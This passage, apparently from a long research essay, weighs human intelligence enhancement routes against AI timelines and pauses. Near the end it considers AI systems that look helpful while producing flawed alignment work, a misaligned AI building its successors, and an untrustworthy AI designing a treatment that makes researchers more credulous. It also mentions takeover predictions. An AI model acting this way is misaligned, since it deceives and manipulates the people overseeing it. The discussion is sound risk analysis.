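He also claims that the returns to intelligence increase, so that going from an IQ of 130 to 160 does the world much more good than going from 100 to 130, but he marks this "citation needed". Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported in 2008 that among people who had been exceptional at mathematics at 13 and later earned similar degrees, those with higher scores published more science and obtained more patents. So ability still matters near the top, but this doesn't show that each extra point is worth more than the last.

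A weak method could still be worth working on if it helped the people working on strong ones. Benson-Tilsen imagines five researchers working on strong methods. If one stopped in order to persuade the other four to take piracetam, a supposed memory drug, those four would have to become 25 per cent more productive to make up for the lost work, which no known drug would achieve. With 16 researchers, the other 15 would need to gain only 7 per cent, and he thinks perhaps the sixteenth should work on weak methods.

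### The best case for many small effects

Benson-Tilsen does not want to discourage people from pursuing weak methods, and says that a new weak method that worked and could spread widely would nearly refute his argument. It might also attract money to stronger methods, or give people another source of hope and so make them less eager to build advanced AI. If a weak method already worked, and spreading it were much easier than inventing a strong one, he would consider spreading it a top priority.

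He also suggests why earlier attempts might have failed even if stacking can work. Perhaps g depends on many parts of the brain, and each needs only a slight adjustment. Experimenters who tried one adjustment at a time would then find almost nothing, but making many adjustments through different pathways could produce a medium gain or more.

Genetics supports the idea that many small gains could add up, since germline engineering is a plan to combine thousands of tiny effects. But genes act on every part of a developing brain, whereas the drugs and devices available to adults affect far fewer mechanisms. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects genetic gains to keep adding up after non-genetic gains have levelled off.

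Testing the whole bundle would need far fewer people than testing each method separately. A trial needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 SD. If ten such gains added up to 1 SD, a trial that gave one group all ten methods and the other group ten placebos would need only about 16 people in each. George's 14-day programme was such a bundle, but without a placebo. A better trial would also recruit people who already slept well and scored highly, so that a gain could not come merely from repairing deficits.

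## What could go wrong if some people were made much smarter?

A method that worked well could still backfire if the people it made smarter sped up AI instead of making it safe, gained power over everyone else, or came to want different things. In November 2025, Benson-Tilsen, whose own work promotes germline engineering, wrote as tsvibt about why he expects smarter people to lower the risk that AI wipes out humanity. Two months later, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he listed every reason he could think of why they might raise it. He doesn't believe all of these reasons, but some give him pause.

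The second essay assumes gains of 30 to 50 IQ points and a method anyone can use. Benson-Tilsen thinks reserving enhancement for morally good people would be unworkable and probably wrong.

### The case that it would help

He starts from the premise that people generally do more good when they can understand and affect more of the world, and that intelligence helps them do so. One argument he draws from this is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, it is easier to build an AI that does enormous damage than one that benefits people, so extra intelligence should help the careful side more.

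Making people smarter might also weaken the motive for building dangerous AI. AI's supporters promise cures, cheap energy and faster science, and millions of geniuses could provide much of that. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that enhanced people might design better treaties and regulations even if they never solved alignment.

Benson-Tilsen sees some benefit even in making AI developers smarter. Most of them don't want to die, and people who understand a danger well enough will fear it even when it is invisible. For example, people recoil from a needle that has just been in someone with HIV because they know how infection works. He accepts that clever people can fool themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them.

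The behaviour of today's AI investors is evidence against this last hope. Mother Jones (2026) notes that some of the billionaires building AI continue even though they admit it could cause human extinction. Money and competition seem to keep them going at least as much as any failure to understand the danger.

### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives a short argument for enhancement. Someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good, and that lowering it would too, is claiming that people happen to be at, or very near, the best level. Few of the possible levels can be peaks, where a change in either direction makes things worse, so they need to explain why the current level is one. If they can't, they may be biased towards the way things are.

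Bostrom and Ord also imagine a poison in the water supply that makes everyone slightly less intelligent. A safe treatment permanently raises intelligence just enough to cancel the loss. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people are about to become smarter than they ever were. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that people who oppose enhancement don't really object to higher intelligence itself.

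Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AI. He argues that making people less smart would not reduce the risk and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so making people smarter would probably reduce the risk. He says this is not really a proof.

The first line of argument is weaker than it looks. AI-risk pessimists believe that clever people are building something nobody can control. If people were slightly less intelligent, they would take longer to build it and might be safer for a while. Someone who accepts that unattractive conclusion is not biased and passes the test.

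Today's level might be a peak because laws, schools and customs developed around people with today's abilities, and a rapid change in either direction would strain them. Benson-Tilsen raises this objection himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Bostrom and Ord answer a similar worry by saying that society would have to adjust only once but would benefit permanently. That answer works well for school curricula but poorly if the disruption lets somebody build a lethal AI, because nobody would be left to benefit.

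Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, since a peak is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. The test therefore supports a gain of a few IQ points more strongly than a gain of 7 standard deviations. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argued that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they had missed one way of answering it.

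### Would smarter people speed up AI?

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" AI research, which scales up proven ideas in large data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and may need only an ordinary computer. He expects enhancement to speed up Blue research more, because it is short of hard ideas. Regulators can find a data centre by its electricity use, but they can't easily find someone thinking at home. If the pause in the pessimists' plan mainly restricted chips, enhanced people could spend it inventing methods that need fewer of them, and the pause might end sooner.

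Making people smarter might help alignment less than it helps AI development. An AI developer can try an idea, see whether it works and combine it with other ideas. Progress in alignment often means learning why a type of solution fails, and newcomers have to absorb those lessons before they can contribute. Alignment work also takes patience, humility and a talent for finding one's own mistakes, which are less closely related to IQ.

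Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Benson-Tilsen alludes to, shows how much this could matter. If enhancement makes a share *p* of the work go *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. Enhanced people do the purely technical part of any research ten times faster.
2. That part makes up 80 per cent of AI research, which therefore goes 3.6 times faster. It makes up 50 per cent of alignment research, which goes 1.8 times faster.
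3. Without enhancement, superhuman AI would take 20 years and alignment 40. With it, they take 5.6 and 22.

Alignment now arrives about 16 years too late instead of 20, so a shorter pause would be enough. But the world has less than six years to agree on one, instead of 20.

The example assumes that today's researchers would eventually succeed. If the pessimists are right that they would not, the value of enhancement depends on whether enhanced people could solve alignment at all, not on how much sooner they would solve it. Making a solution possible would be very valuable, provided that something held AI back for long enough.

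Small gains in intelligence may be worse than large ones in this respect. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment benefits mostly from extremely smart people, while AI companies can also use many people who are somewhat smarter. A pill that gave everyone a few IQ points would therefore help AI companies more than alignment, although it might not help either much.

AI companies could also recruit enhanced people by offering more money and status than alignment research does. Some heavy investors in AI already have a stake in enhancement too. Mother Jones lists Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among the backers of companies that screen or hope to edit embryos. Governments might also rush to build AI because they fear a rival's enhanced population.

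### More capable but not wiser

Benson-Tilsen argues that raising IQ without raising wisdom could be dangerous when people are already handling technologies that could kill everyone, and compares it to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength. The child would be a menace unless they also had an adult's self-control.

A commenter on the essay offered some evidence that wisdom lags behind intelligence. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and pointed out that almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Ten years ago they might not have heard of it, but that no longer explains their inaction. The commenter concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little to improve "strategic competence", roughly the ability to see what matters most and act on it.

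The estimate of 11 million people with IQs above 145 assumes a world average of 100. With an average of 90 it drops to about one million, and the commenter's later country-by-country estimates fell in between. The larger problem is that hardly anyone at any level of intelligence works on AI safety, so it is more useful to compare rates. If the world's 600 or so technical safety researchers have an average IQ of 135 with an SD of 10, about 95 of them are above 145. That is roughly 9 per million people at that level, using the 11 million estimate, compared with less than 0.1 per million for the whole world. On these figures, people above 145 are more than a hundred times as likely as others to do this work.

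Education and wealth probably explain part of that difference. People with IQs above 145 are presumably also heavily overrepresented at AI companies, which have far more jobs than the safety field. So the numbers are some evidence that intelligence leads people to safety work, but it may still lead more of them to build AI.

Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking about the question. He guessed that enhancement would still be valuable, and that good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture around enhanced children would become more important. In his first essay, he had argued that judgement is a difficult mental task, so people with more brainpower should get better at it. He also wrote there that if society reliably turns intelligence into harm, fixing society is another hard problem that needs smarter people. This last argument is too broad, because it would justify increasing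 intelligence again however badly the previous increase had gone.

Another commenter wanted a "WQ" test for wisdom to complement the IQ test. Without one, researchers have no measurable target. The commenter thought wisdom was easier to teach than other mental abilities but harder to raise biologically. If so, training might be most useful alongside a stronger method of enhancement.

### The first people to be enhanced

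Benson-Tilsen thinks wide access would protect against abuse of power, because a majority that became smarter could still restrain a minority. But any new method starts with few users. They might form a close group, share the same mistakes and stop checking one another. Everyone else might also trust them too much.

The first users may also be unusually reckless, since anyone who volunteers for an unproven brain treatment has ignored some good reasons to wait. A drug or implant would make those risk-takers smarter, whereas with germline engineering the parents choose the risk for their children, who may or may not take after them.

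Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *If Anyone Builds It* that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. They think the problem is manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, become smarter slowly and work in an institution with good incentives. Such a programme would be much more selective than one with the open access Benson-Tilsen assumes.

Choosing whom to enhance is easier with adults than with embryos, because adults have a record of past behavior. A committee could choose a 45-year-old who had admitted mistakes in public and given up power when asked. It could also limit who received an implant or an upload, at least at first, because both need scarce equipment, but it would soon lose control over who took a cheap pill.

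### Are enhanced humans "pre-aligned"?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced people could be trusted because they would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. The very intelligent people alive today are partial evidence for this. They range from kind to cruel, as other people do, but they do not have alien goals, and others have some chance of telling which of them are decent.

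Some LessWrong readers find it inconsistent to trust a person to stay good while becoming far more intelligent, but not to trust an AI that behaves well now. The usual answer is that a kind person acts on kind motives, while training may have taught an AI only to produce kind-looking output. That difference is real, but it matters little if the enhancement changes the person's motives.

The term "pre-aligned" is also less reassuring than it sounds. Ordinary human motives include ambition and loyalty to one's own group, and dictators have had human brains too. The LessWrong essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* considers the most favourable case, a fast-running copy of a person that shares all of that person's values, and argues that it shows alignment between unequal minds is possible. But the essay also imagines the original making the copy work constantly for no reward, and the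 copy trying to break out and take back its life. They would come into conflict despite sharing the same values, because both would want the same life and only one could have it.

Some medical evidence suggests that changes to the brain can easily alter what people want. Dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine to help people with Parkinson's disease move, seem to have unintentionally changed some patients' priorities. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on more than 3,000 patients and found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17 per cent of those taking the drugs and 7 per cent of those who were not. Those affected kept the same brain structure and remained recognisably themselves, and lowering the dose often helps.

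The premise therefore holds best for methods that change the brain least. Training and ordinary stimulants leave the brain's structure alone. An implant that linked distant areas would give a person connections no human has ever had, so they would not have quite the same kind of brain. An edited upload could differ most from a human brain, and its values could drift even before anyone edited it.

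Germline engineering falls in between. Every variant it used could come from people alive today, and the brain would grow in the normal way. But nobody has carried so many of the favourable variants at once, and a child 7 SDs above the mean would have an unusual upbringing. Benson-Tilsen worries that society would be worse at passing on its values to such people, supporting them and noticing when they were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim only about "modestly smarter" humans, and someone smarter than anyone in history probably doesn't fit that description.

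### How the routes compare

| Route | Can people undo it? | Does the person consent? | How soon would errors show? | Can the result copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Mostly, though habits and loyalties last | Yes | Months, but harm to a whole field could go unnoticed | No |
| Stimulation through the skull | Usually, by stopping | Yes | Days to weeks | No |
| Stimulant drugs | Usually, by stopping | Yes | Weeks for common effects | No |
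| Drugs that reopen learning | Not the memories lost or habits gained | Yes, but to unknown effects | Months to years | No |
| Implants and brain links | Partly, since dead neurons don't return | Yes | Weeks to years | Only the software |
| Added brain tissue | Hardly, once it has grown connections | Yes | Months to years | No |
| Uploading | Edits yes, the scan no | The original does, before dying | Quickly, if testers know what to look for | Yes |
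| Germline engineering | No | No, the parents decide | Years to decades | Only through having children |

The clearest advantage of the non-genetic routes is that the person being enhanced can consent. Francis Collins, then head of the US National Institutes of Health, objected in a collection of expert opinions on gene editing (Collins, Bao and colleagues) that future generations cannot consent to changes in their genes. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, accepts that the baby has no say, but adds that engineers could choose variants that favour good health and sanity.

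Australia, the European Union, Britain, the United States and China prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, according to Mother Jones. A ban gives society time to decide, but it doesn't stop everyone. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and went to prison for three years.

An adult's consent has limits too. Someone whose values shift may like the new ones, so asking them afterwards whether they are happy would not reveal the problem. A volunteer could name a few friends beforehand and agree to stop if they reported a worrying change. That would work for a drug or a device with an off switch. For an upload, going back means restoring a saved state and erasing everything the person has experienced since, and the later version might well refuse.

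Early trials can also miss serious harms. If none of *n* people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. So if 30 people received implants and none had a personality change, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as 10 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would require about 300 patients, each checked for changes in what they cared about as well as for infections.

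Germline engineering has the slowest feedback. Suppose clinics produced 100 enhanced babies in the first year and increased that number by 50 per cent each year. By the time the first ones turned 20, there would be about 665,000, and a fault that appeared only in adulthood could affect them all. Regulators could limit the numbers until the first group had grown up, but the delay would make the method much less useful to anyone who needed results soon.

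The genetic changes would at least spread slowly. An enhanced person who had a child with an unenhanced partner would pass on about half of the added variants, a generation later. But an upload could produce a thousand copies with the same hidden fault as soon as it had enough chips.

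## Which route could help soonest if powerful AI is a few years away?

If powerful AI is a few years away, only training, existing drugs and stimulation through the skull could help in time, and their effects are small. The more ambitious methods would take decades. The ranking of routes therefore depends on their time to impact, meaning the years from starting work on a route until the people it enhances have produced useful results.

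### Adding up the years

Time to impact is the sum of five periods:

*T* = research + human trials + delivery + growing up or retraining + alignment work

The research period ends when there is something worth trying in people. The delivery period is the time it takes to reach enough researchers to matter, say a hundred. The retraining period includes learning to use an implant, or studying while a drug makes the brain easier to change. The final period is the time the enhanced people need to finish a few projects. Solving alignment could take them much longer, but nobody can estimate how long, so this period is set at two to five years for almost every route.

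The table counts in years from the end of 2026. Asterisks mark figures based on published estimates, and all the others are rough assumptions.

| Route | Research | Human trials | Delivery | Growing up or retraining | Alignment work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or existing drugs | 0 | 1 | 0–1 | 0 | 2–5 | 3–7 |
| Stimulation through the skull | 0–2 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 0 | 2–5 | 3–10 |
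| Small implants (thousands of connections) | 3–8 | 4–8 | 1–5 | 1–2 | 2–5 | 11–28 |
| Drugs that reopen learning | 5–10 | 5–8 | 1 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 14–27 |
| Added brain tissue | 5–15 | 5–8 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 14–34 |
| Uploading | 22–72* | 1–3 | 1* | 0–1 | 0–1 | 24–78 |
| Germline engineering | 5–8* | 1–3 | 1–3 | 16–25 | 2–5 | 25–44 |
| Large implants (a million connections) | 20–30 | 5–10 | 2–5 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 30–53 |

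Implant trials have been slow. The BrainGate project put an electrode array into a paralysed man's brain in 2004, and Neuralink's pivotal trial is only now beginning. Neuralink has given implants to a little over 30 people in almost three years. At that rate, implanting a hundred researchers would take about ten years. Approval would speed this up, but it would cover patients, so researchers might still have to find a trial that accepts healthy people.

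Going from Neuralink's 1,000 channels to a million connections would take about ten doublings. If each doubling takes two or three years, the research will take 20 to 30 years. But Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, the research would take about 70 years.

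The range for uploading is 22 to 72 years. The low end is Schons's optimistic date, the late 2040s, and the high end is 50 years later. He expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s at best. His date for humans is for a generic brain, and copying a particular researcher could take longer. An upload running at five times normal speed would finish its alignment work a few years sooner, but that hardly changes the total.

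Some people have hoped for much faster progress. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) invited researchers to look for neurotechnologies that could advance "soon enough to matter" if AI came early. Rao's record of that workshop includes a guess of ten years for a detailed emulation, which would cut the total for uploading to between 12 and 16 years, well ahead of genetics. But Schons's later estimate rests on much more work, including discussions with over 50 researchers.

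The research figure for germline engineering comes from the head of a gene-editing company, who guessed in 2025 that the field was five to eight years from being able to produce exceptionally intelligent children. People who run such companies tend to be optimistic, and several countries ban the procedure. If regulators waited until the first children turned 20 before allowing many more, the total would rise to between 45 and 64 years.

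On these figures, only large implants and uploading are "slower than genetics", and uploading would roughly tie if Schons's optimistic date held. Benson-Tilsen ranks drugs and training low because he thinks their effects are weak, and he has never claimed that they are slow. He would like something faster than germline engineering but doesn't see anything that seems likely to work.

The lowest totals require every step to go as fast as it could, which is rare in large research projects. But some steps could overlap. For instance, alignment researchers who volunteered for an early trial would not have to wait for delivery.

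### How soon might powerful AI arrive?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on it for research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only a 50 per cent chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

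Lifland and colleagues' main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

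Their model was badly wrong in August, and they are not yet sure why. That is a reason to be careful with its new results, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher as early as February 2027. The simpler methods they tried, most of which extend recent trends, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

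The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May the institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. For superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, the median year was 2047.

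Those dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the experts' figures imply that the chance of AGI is about 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

The panel may have been too cautious. METR measures how long a human expert would need for the longest software task that AI can complete with 80 per cent success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new model. The panel also answered six months before METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic.

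Other forecasters fall between the two groups. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that this difference is not huge and that the world needs a workable plan either way. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Paul Christiano's prediction that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, but also collects the views of many sceptics.

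### The case against confident short forecasts

Benson-Tilsen thinks that people trying to reduce the danger from AGI put too much effort into plans that help only if it arrives within ten years. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave AGI a 3 to 10 per cent chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45 per cent in the 45 years after that. His median was around 2075. He also said he had almost no idea how much more people would need to understand to build it.

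He explained his reasoning, writing as Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with fellow researcher Abram Demski. He thinks building a very capable mind takes many separate ideas about how minds work. Evolution found these ideas through an enormous search, with rich feedback on how well each design did, but he says human researchers have found only a few.

Tsvi argues that the growing list of things AI can do is only weak evidence that the missing ideas are close, because a system can learn a task from human examples without being able to form new concepts. Children largely work out for themselves what a chair is, then learn the word for it. He thinks language models don't learn this way.

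Demski, who gave about even odds of rapidly self-improving AI by 2029, partly agreed, accepting that a model that only imitated human writing might well stop improving at around human level. But developers had already gone beyond imitation twice in a few years, first by training models on people's judgements of which answers were better, and later by training them on problems whose answers a computer could check. Developers can also retry failed attempts as often as they like. They don't have to fix every weakness, because AI only has to become good enough at AI research to take over the rest of the work.

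Demski said he tended to think superintelligence was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen, but expected it within ten years after talking to Kokotajlo.

Events since then have favoured Demski. He and Benson-Tilsen had agreed that language models did badly on unfamiliar mathematics, but the best models no longer do. METR's estimate also suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI research, as Demski's argument requires. Benson-Tilsen's point is still a good reason not to be certain, because models that succeed on problems with checkable answers may not succeed at work whose answers nobody can check. But it supports a median of 2075 much less than it did in 2025.

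His argument about funding doesn't depend on his dates. Suppose everyone agrees, correctly, that there is a 70 per cent chance of powerful AI within ten years. If every funder then pays only for the most urgent projects, a project that would help in 30 years gets nothing, even though there is a 30 per cent chance that powerful AI will take more than ten years. People also stop proposing slow projects because they expect no money, so funders see no good ones to support.

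Benson-Tilsen thinks everyone will die if AGI comes within five years, because nobody will have solved alignment by then. Many people could do nothing useful in that case, so he wants them to work on something that would help in 20 or 50 years. Someone who thinks a late pause or partial solution could still save the world would put more effort into the near term.

### What a pause would buy

Proposals for slowing AI down differ in how long the slowdown would last. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, partly to allow more time for alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. A reader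 of the plan preferred tight restrictions on computing power, which he thought might gain 15 to 30 years.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team propose a treaty to halt dangerous AI advances until development can proceed safely. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

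The AI Futures Project's scenario, published with its plan in July, assumed that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a delay. If it would now arrive at the end of 2027, the same ten-year delay would end in 2037. The next table assumes the 2027 date, which leaves about one year without a pause, 11 years with a ten-year pause and 31 years with a 30-year pause. "Yes" means only that a route would have enough time, not that it would work.

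| Route | No pause | 10-year pause | 30-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or existing drugs | A few months of benefit | Yes | Yes |
| Stimulation through the skull | A few months at most | Yes | Yes |
| Small implants | No | Only if every step goes well | Yes |
| Drugs that reopen learning | No | No | Yes |
| Added brain tissue | No | No | Probably |
| Uploading | No | No | Only near the earliest date |
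| Germline engineering | No | No | Possibly |
| Large implants | No | No | Only if every step goes well |

Without a pause in AI development, there isn't time for even a one-year trial followed by two years of research. People could still take a course or a pill next month and hope that it helped. Suppose a workshop lasting four and a half days made all of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers 5 to 10 per cent more productive for the remaining year. That would add 30 to 60 person-years of work. Delaying AI by 18 to 37 days would add the same amount without taking researchers away from their work for the workshop.

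A ten-year pause would let researchers test the fast methods properly, drop the ones that fail and improve the rest. A small implant might be ready just before the pause ended, if it helped healthy people at all. Germline engineering would not help, because the oldest enhanced children would be about five when the pause ended.

If powerful AI were 30 years away, germline engineering would probably rank first, since it is the only route where data on living people support a large gain. The first children could be about 25 by then. However, 31 years falls in the first third of germline engineering's range, so small delays would leave them little time to work. The drugs, tissue and small implants would have more time to spare, and any of them that proved as powerful would be the better choice, but none has come close so far.

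These rankings would change considerably if powerful AI arrived in 2050, the experts' median estimate. Without a pause, the world would have about 24 years, and germline engineering would come slightly too late to help. A ten-year pause would extend that to about 34 years and give germline engineering a fair chance of helping in time.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that if today's researchers cannot solve alignment before AGI arrives but enhanced people could, then having enhanced people one year sooner is almost as valuable as having AGI one year later. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, people enhanced through germline engineering would be ready 24 to 43 years after that. Faster research could shorten this gap by at most eight years, because most of the wait is childhood. A pause in AI development would have to cover the rest.

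Starting enhancement research before a pause also matters, because each year of research finished beforehand gives the people it enhances another year of the pause to work on alignment. The head of the gene-editing company thinks alignment is most likely to be solved by smart people working on it now, but that it would be a pity to get a pause and have no plan for using it.

### Pauses that might collapse

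No government could guarantee that a pause would last exactly 30 years. Suppose instead that it has the same chance of collapsing each year and lasts *L* years on average. The chance that it survives for *T* years is then e^(−*T*/*L*). This example sets *T* to the rough midpoints of the earlier ranges: 5 years for training, 20 for small implants and 35 for germline engineering. The example counts only time gained by the pause.

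| Average length of pause | Training finishes in time | Small implants finish in time | Germline engineering finishes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 61% | 14% | 3% |
| 30 years | 85% | 51% | 31% |

If powerful AI is ten years away on average, germline engineering would have to do about 20 times as much good as training to be an equally good bet. If the average is 30 years, it would have to do only 2.7 times as much. The ratio is e^(30/*L*), where *L* is the average in years, because germline engineering would start to help 30 years later than training.

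A pessimist might accept even the ratio of 20. If training has no chance of producing people who can solve alignment, a 3 per cent chance of having such people is better. Someone who thinks today's researchers are fairly close to being able to solve it would make the opposite choice, even if both expected the pause to last equally long.

### Could AI develop the enhancements?

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview was surprised that it had not considered handing the problem to an advanced near-future AI. Benson-Tilsen asked whether the commenter was suggesting doing nothing. He accepted that AI might help with parts of the research, but thought people probably didn't need it and should start now. The commenter denied wanting to wait, and said AI could speed up the same hard work. The commenter added that the next few years would largely settle whether it can.

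AI would help some routes far more than others, because it can speed up research but not the time children take to grow up. If it made the research in the first table ten times faster and changed nothing else, the estimate for uploading would fall from 24–78 years to about 4–13, and the estimate for large implants from 30–53 to 12–26. Germline engineering would fall only from 25–44 to about 21–37. Uploading would go from the slowest route to one of the fastest, and the claim that it is slower than genetics would no longer hold.

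Schons doubts that the gains would be that large. He expects AI to accelerate some parts of emulation research enormously, but the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. If AI made four-fifths of the work in his optimistic 22-year estimate ten times faster but didn't speed up the rest, the research would take about six years (1.8 + 4.4) instead of two. Uploading would still be well ahead of germline engineering.

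The 2026 memo on emulation breaks down what would remain if AGI arrived tomorrow:

1. Working out the rules by which neurons change would take 3 to 12 months. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments.
2. Scanning a mouse, running the emulation and comparing it with a living animal's behaviour would take 2 to 4 months, or longer if something went wrong.
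3. Preparing and scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

These steps would take 7 to 20 months if done one after another. Even the memo's best case of about six months would need roughly $10 billion of equipment. Careful researchers might also want to test on monkeys first. According to the memo, money spent on emulation today would probably have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away, because the field is too small to use it quickly.

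Drugs and implants would probably gain less from AI. AI could suggest better molecules or learn to read neural signals sooner, but doctors would still have to watch volunteers for months or years to find slow side effects. Trials might get shorter if AI could predict those effects reliably, but regulators would want evidence that the predictions were reliable, and collecting it would also take trials.

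All of these gains depend on when the pause begins. The memo's timetable requires a pause that starts after someone has built AGI but before anyone improves it much further. MIRI's team wants to pause earlier, so under their treaty enhancement researchers could use only the AI that already existed. Today's systems might still save them years, though probably not the decades that uploading needs. A plan like *AI 2040*, in which development continues slowly, would give them better tools but also keep more dangerous AI in use.

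### Could AI do the alignment work instead?

An AI that could do decades of neuroscience research in a year could presumably work on alignment directly. If it succeeded, nobody would need enhanced researchers for this purpose. Using AI this way is also the only plan besides training researchers that could produce much within a year or two, which is one reason Christiano and others put some hope in it.

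The pessimists reply that such an AI would already be dangerous, and that people who cannot recognise a good solution could not check its work. Lifland and colleagues share some of this worry. They say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave everyone in an extremely bad position. They do not propose enhancement, but want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

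People disagree about how much can be inferred from today's AI systems about more capable ones. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people once the AIs vastly outnumbered and outthought them, and about how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. If good behaviour carries over to much more capable systems, AI could do most of the alignment work and enhancement would hardly matter. If it doesn't, a model could appear helpful throughout its work on alignment and still produce a flawed solution.

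Using AI to develop enhancements might be safer than using it for alignment research, because people can check more of the results themselves. If an AI proposes a drug, a randomised trial can show whether it works, even if nobody trusts the AI or understands its reasoning. No similar trial can show whether an alignment proposal will work on a superintelligence.

A trial can only detect the effects someone thinks to measure. An untrustworthy AI could design a treatment that raised researchers' test scores and also made them more willing to believe the AI, and no existing test would reliably reveal the second effect. The volunteers would then need at least a couple of years to do any alignment work. Unless someone also slowed AI development, the systems they were studying would improve much faster than they did during that time.
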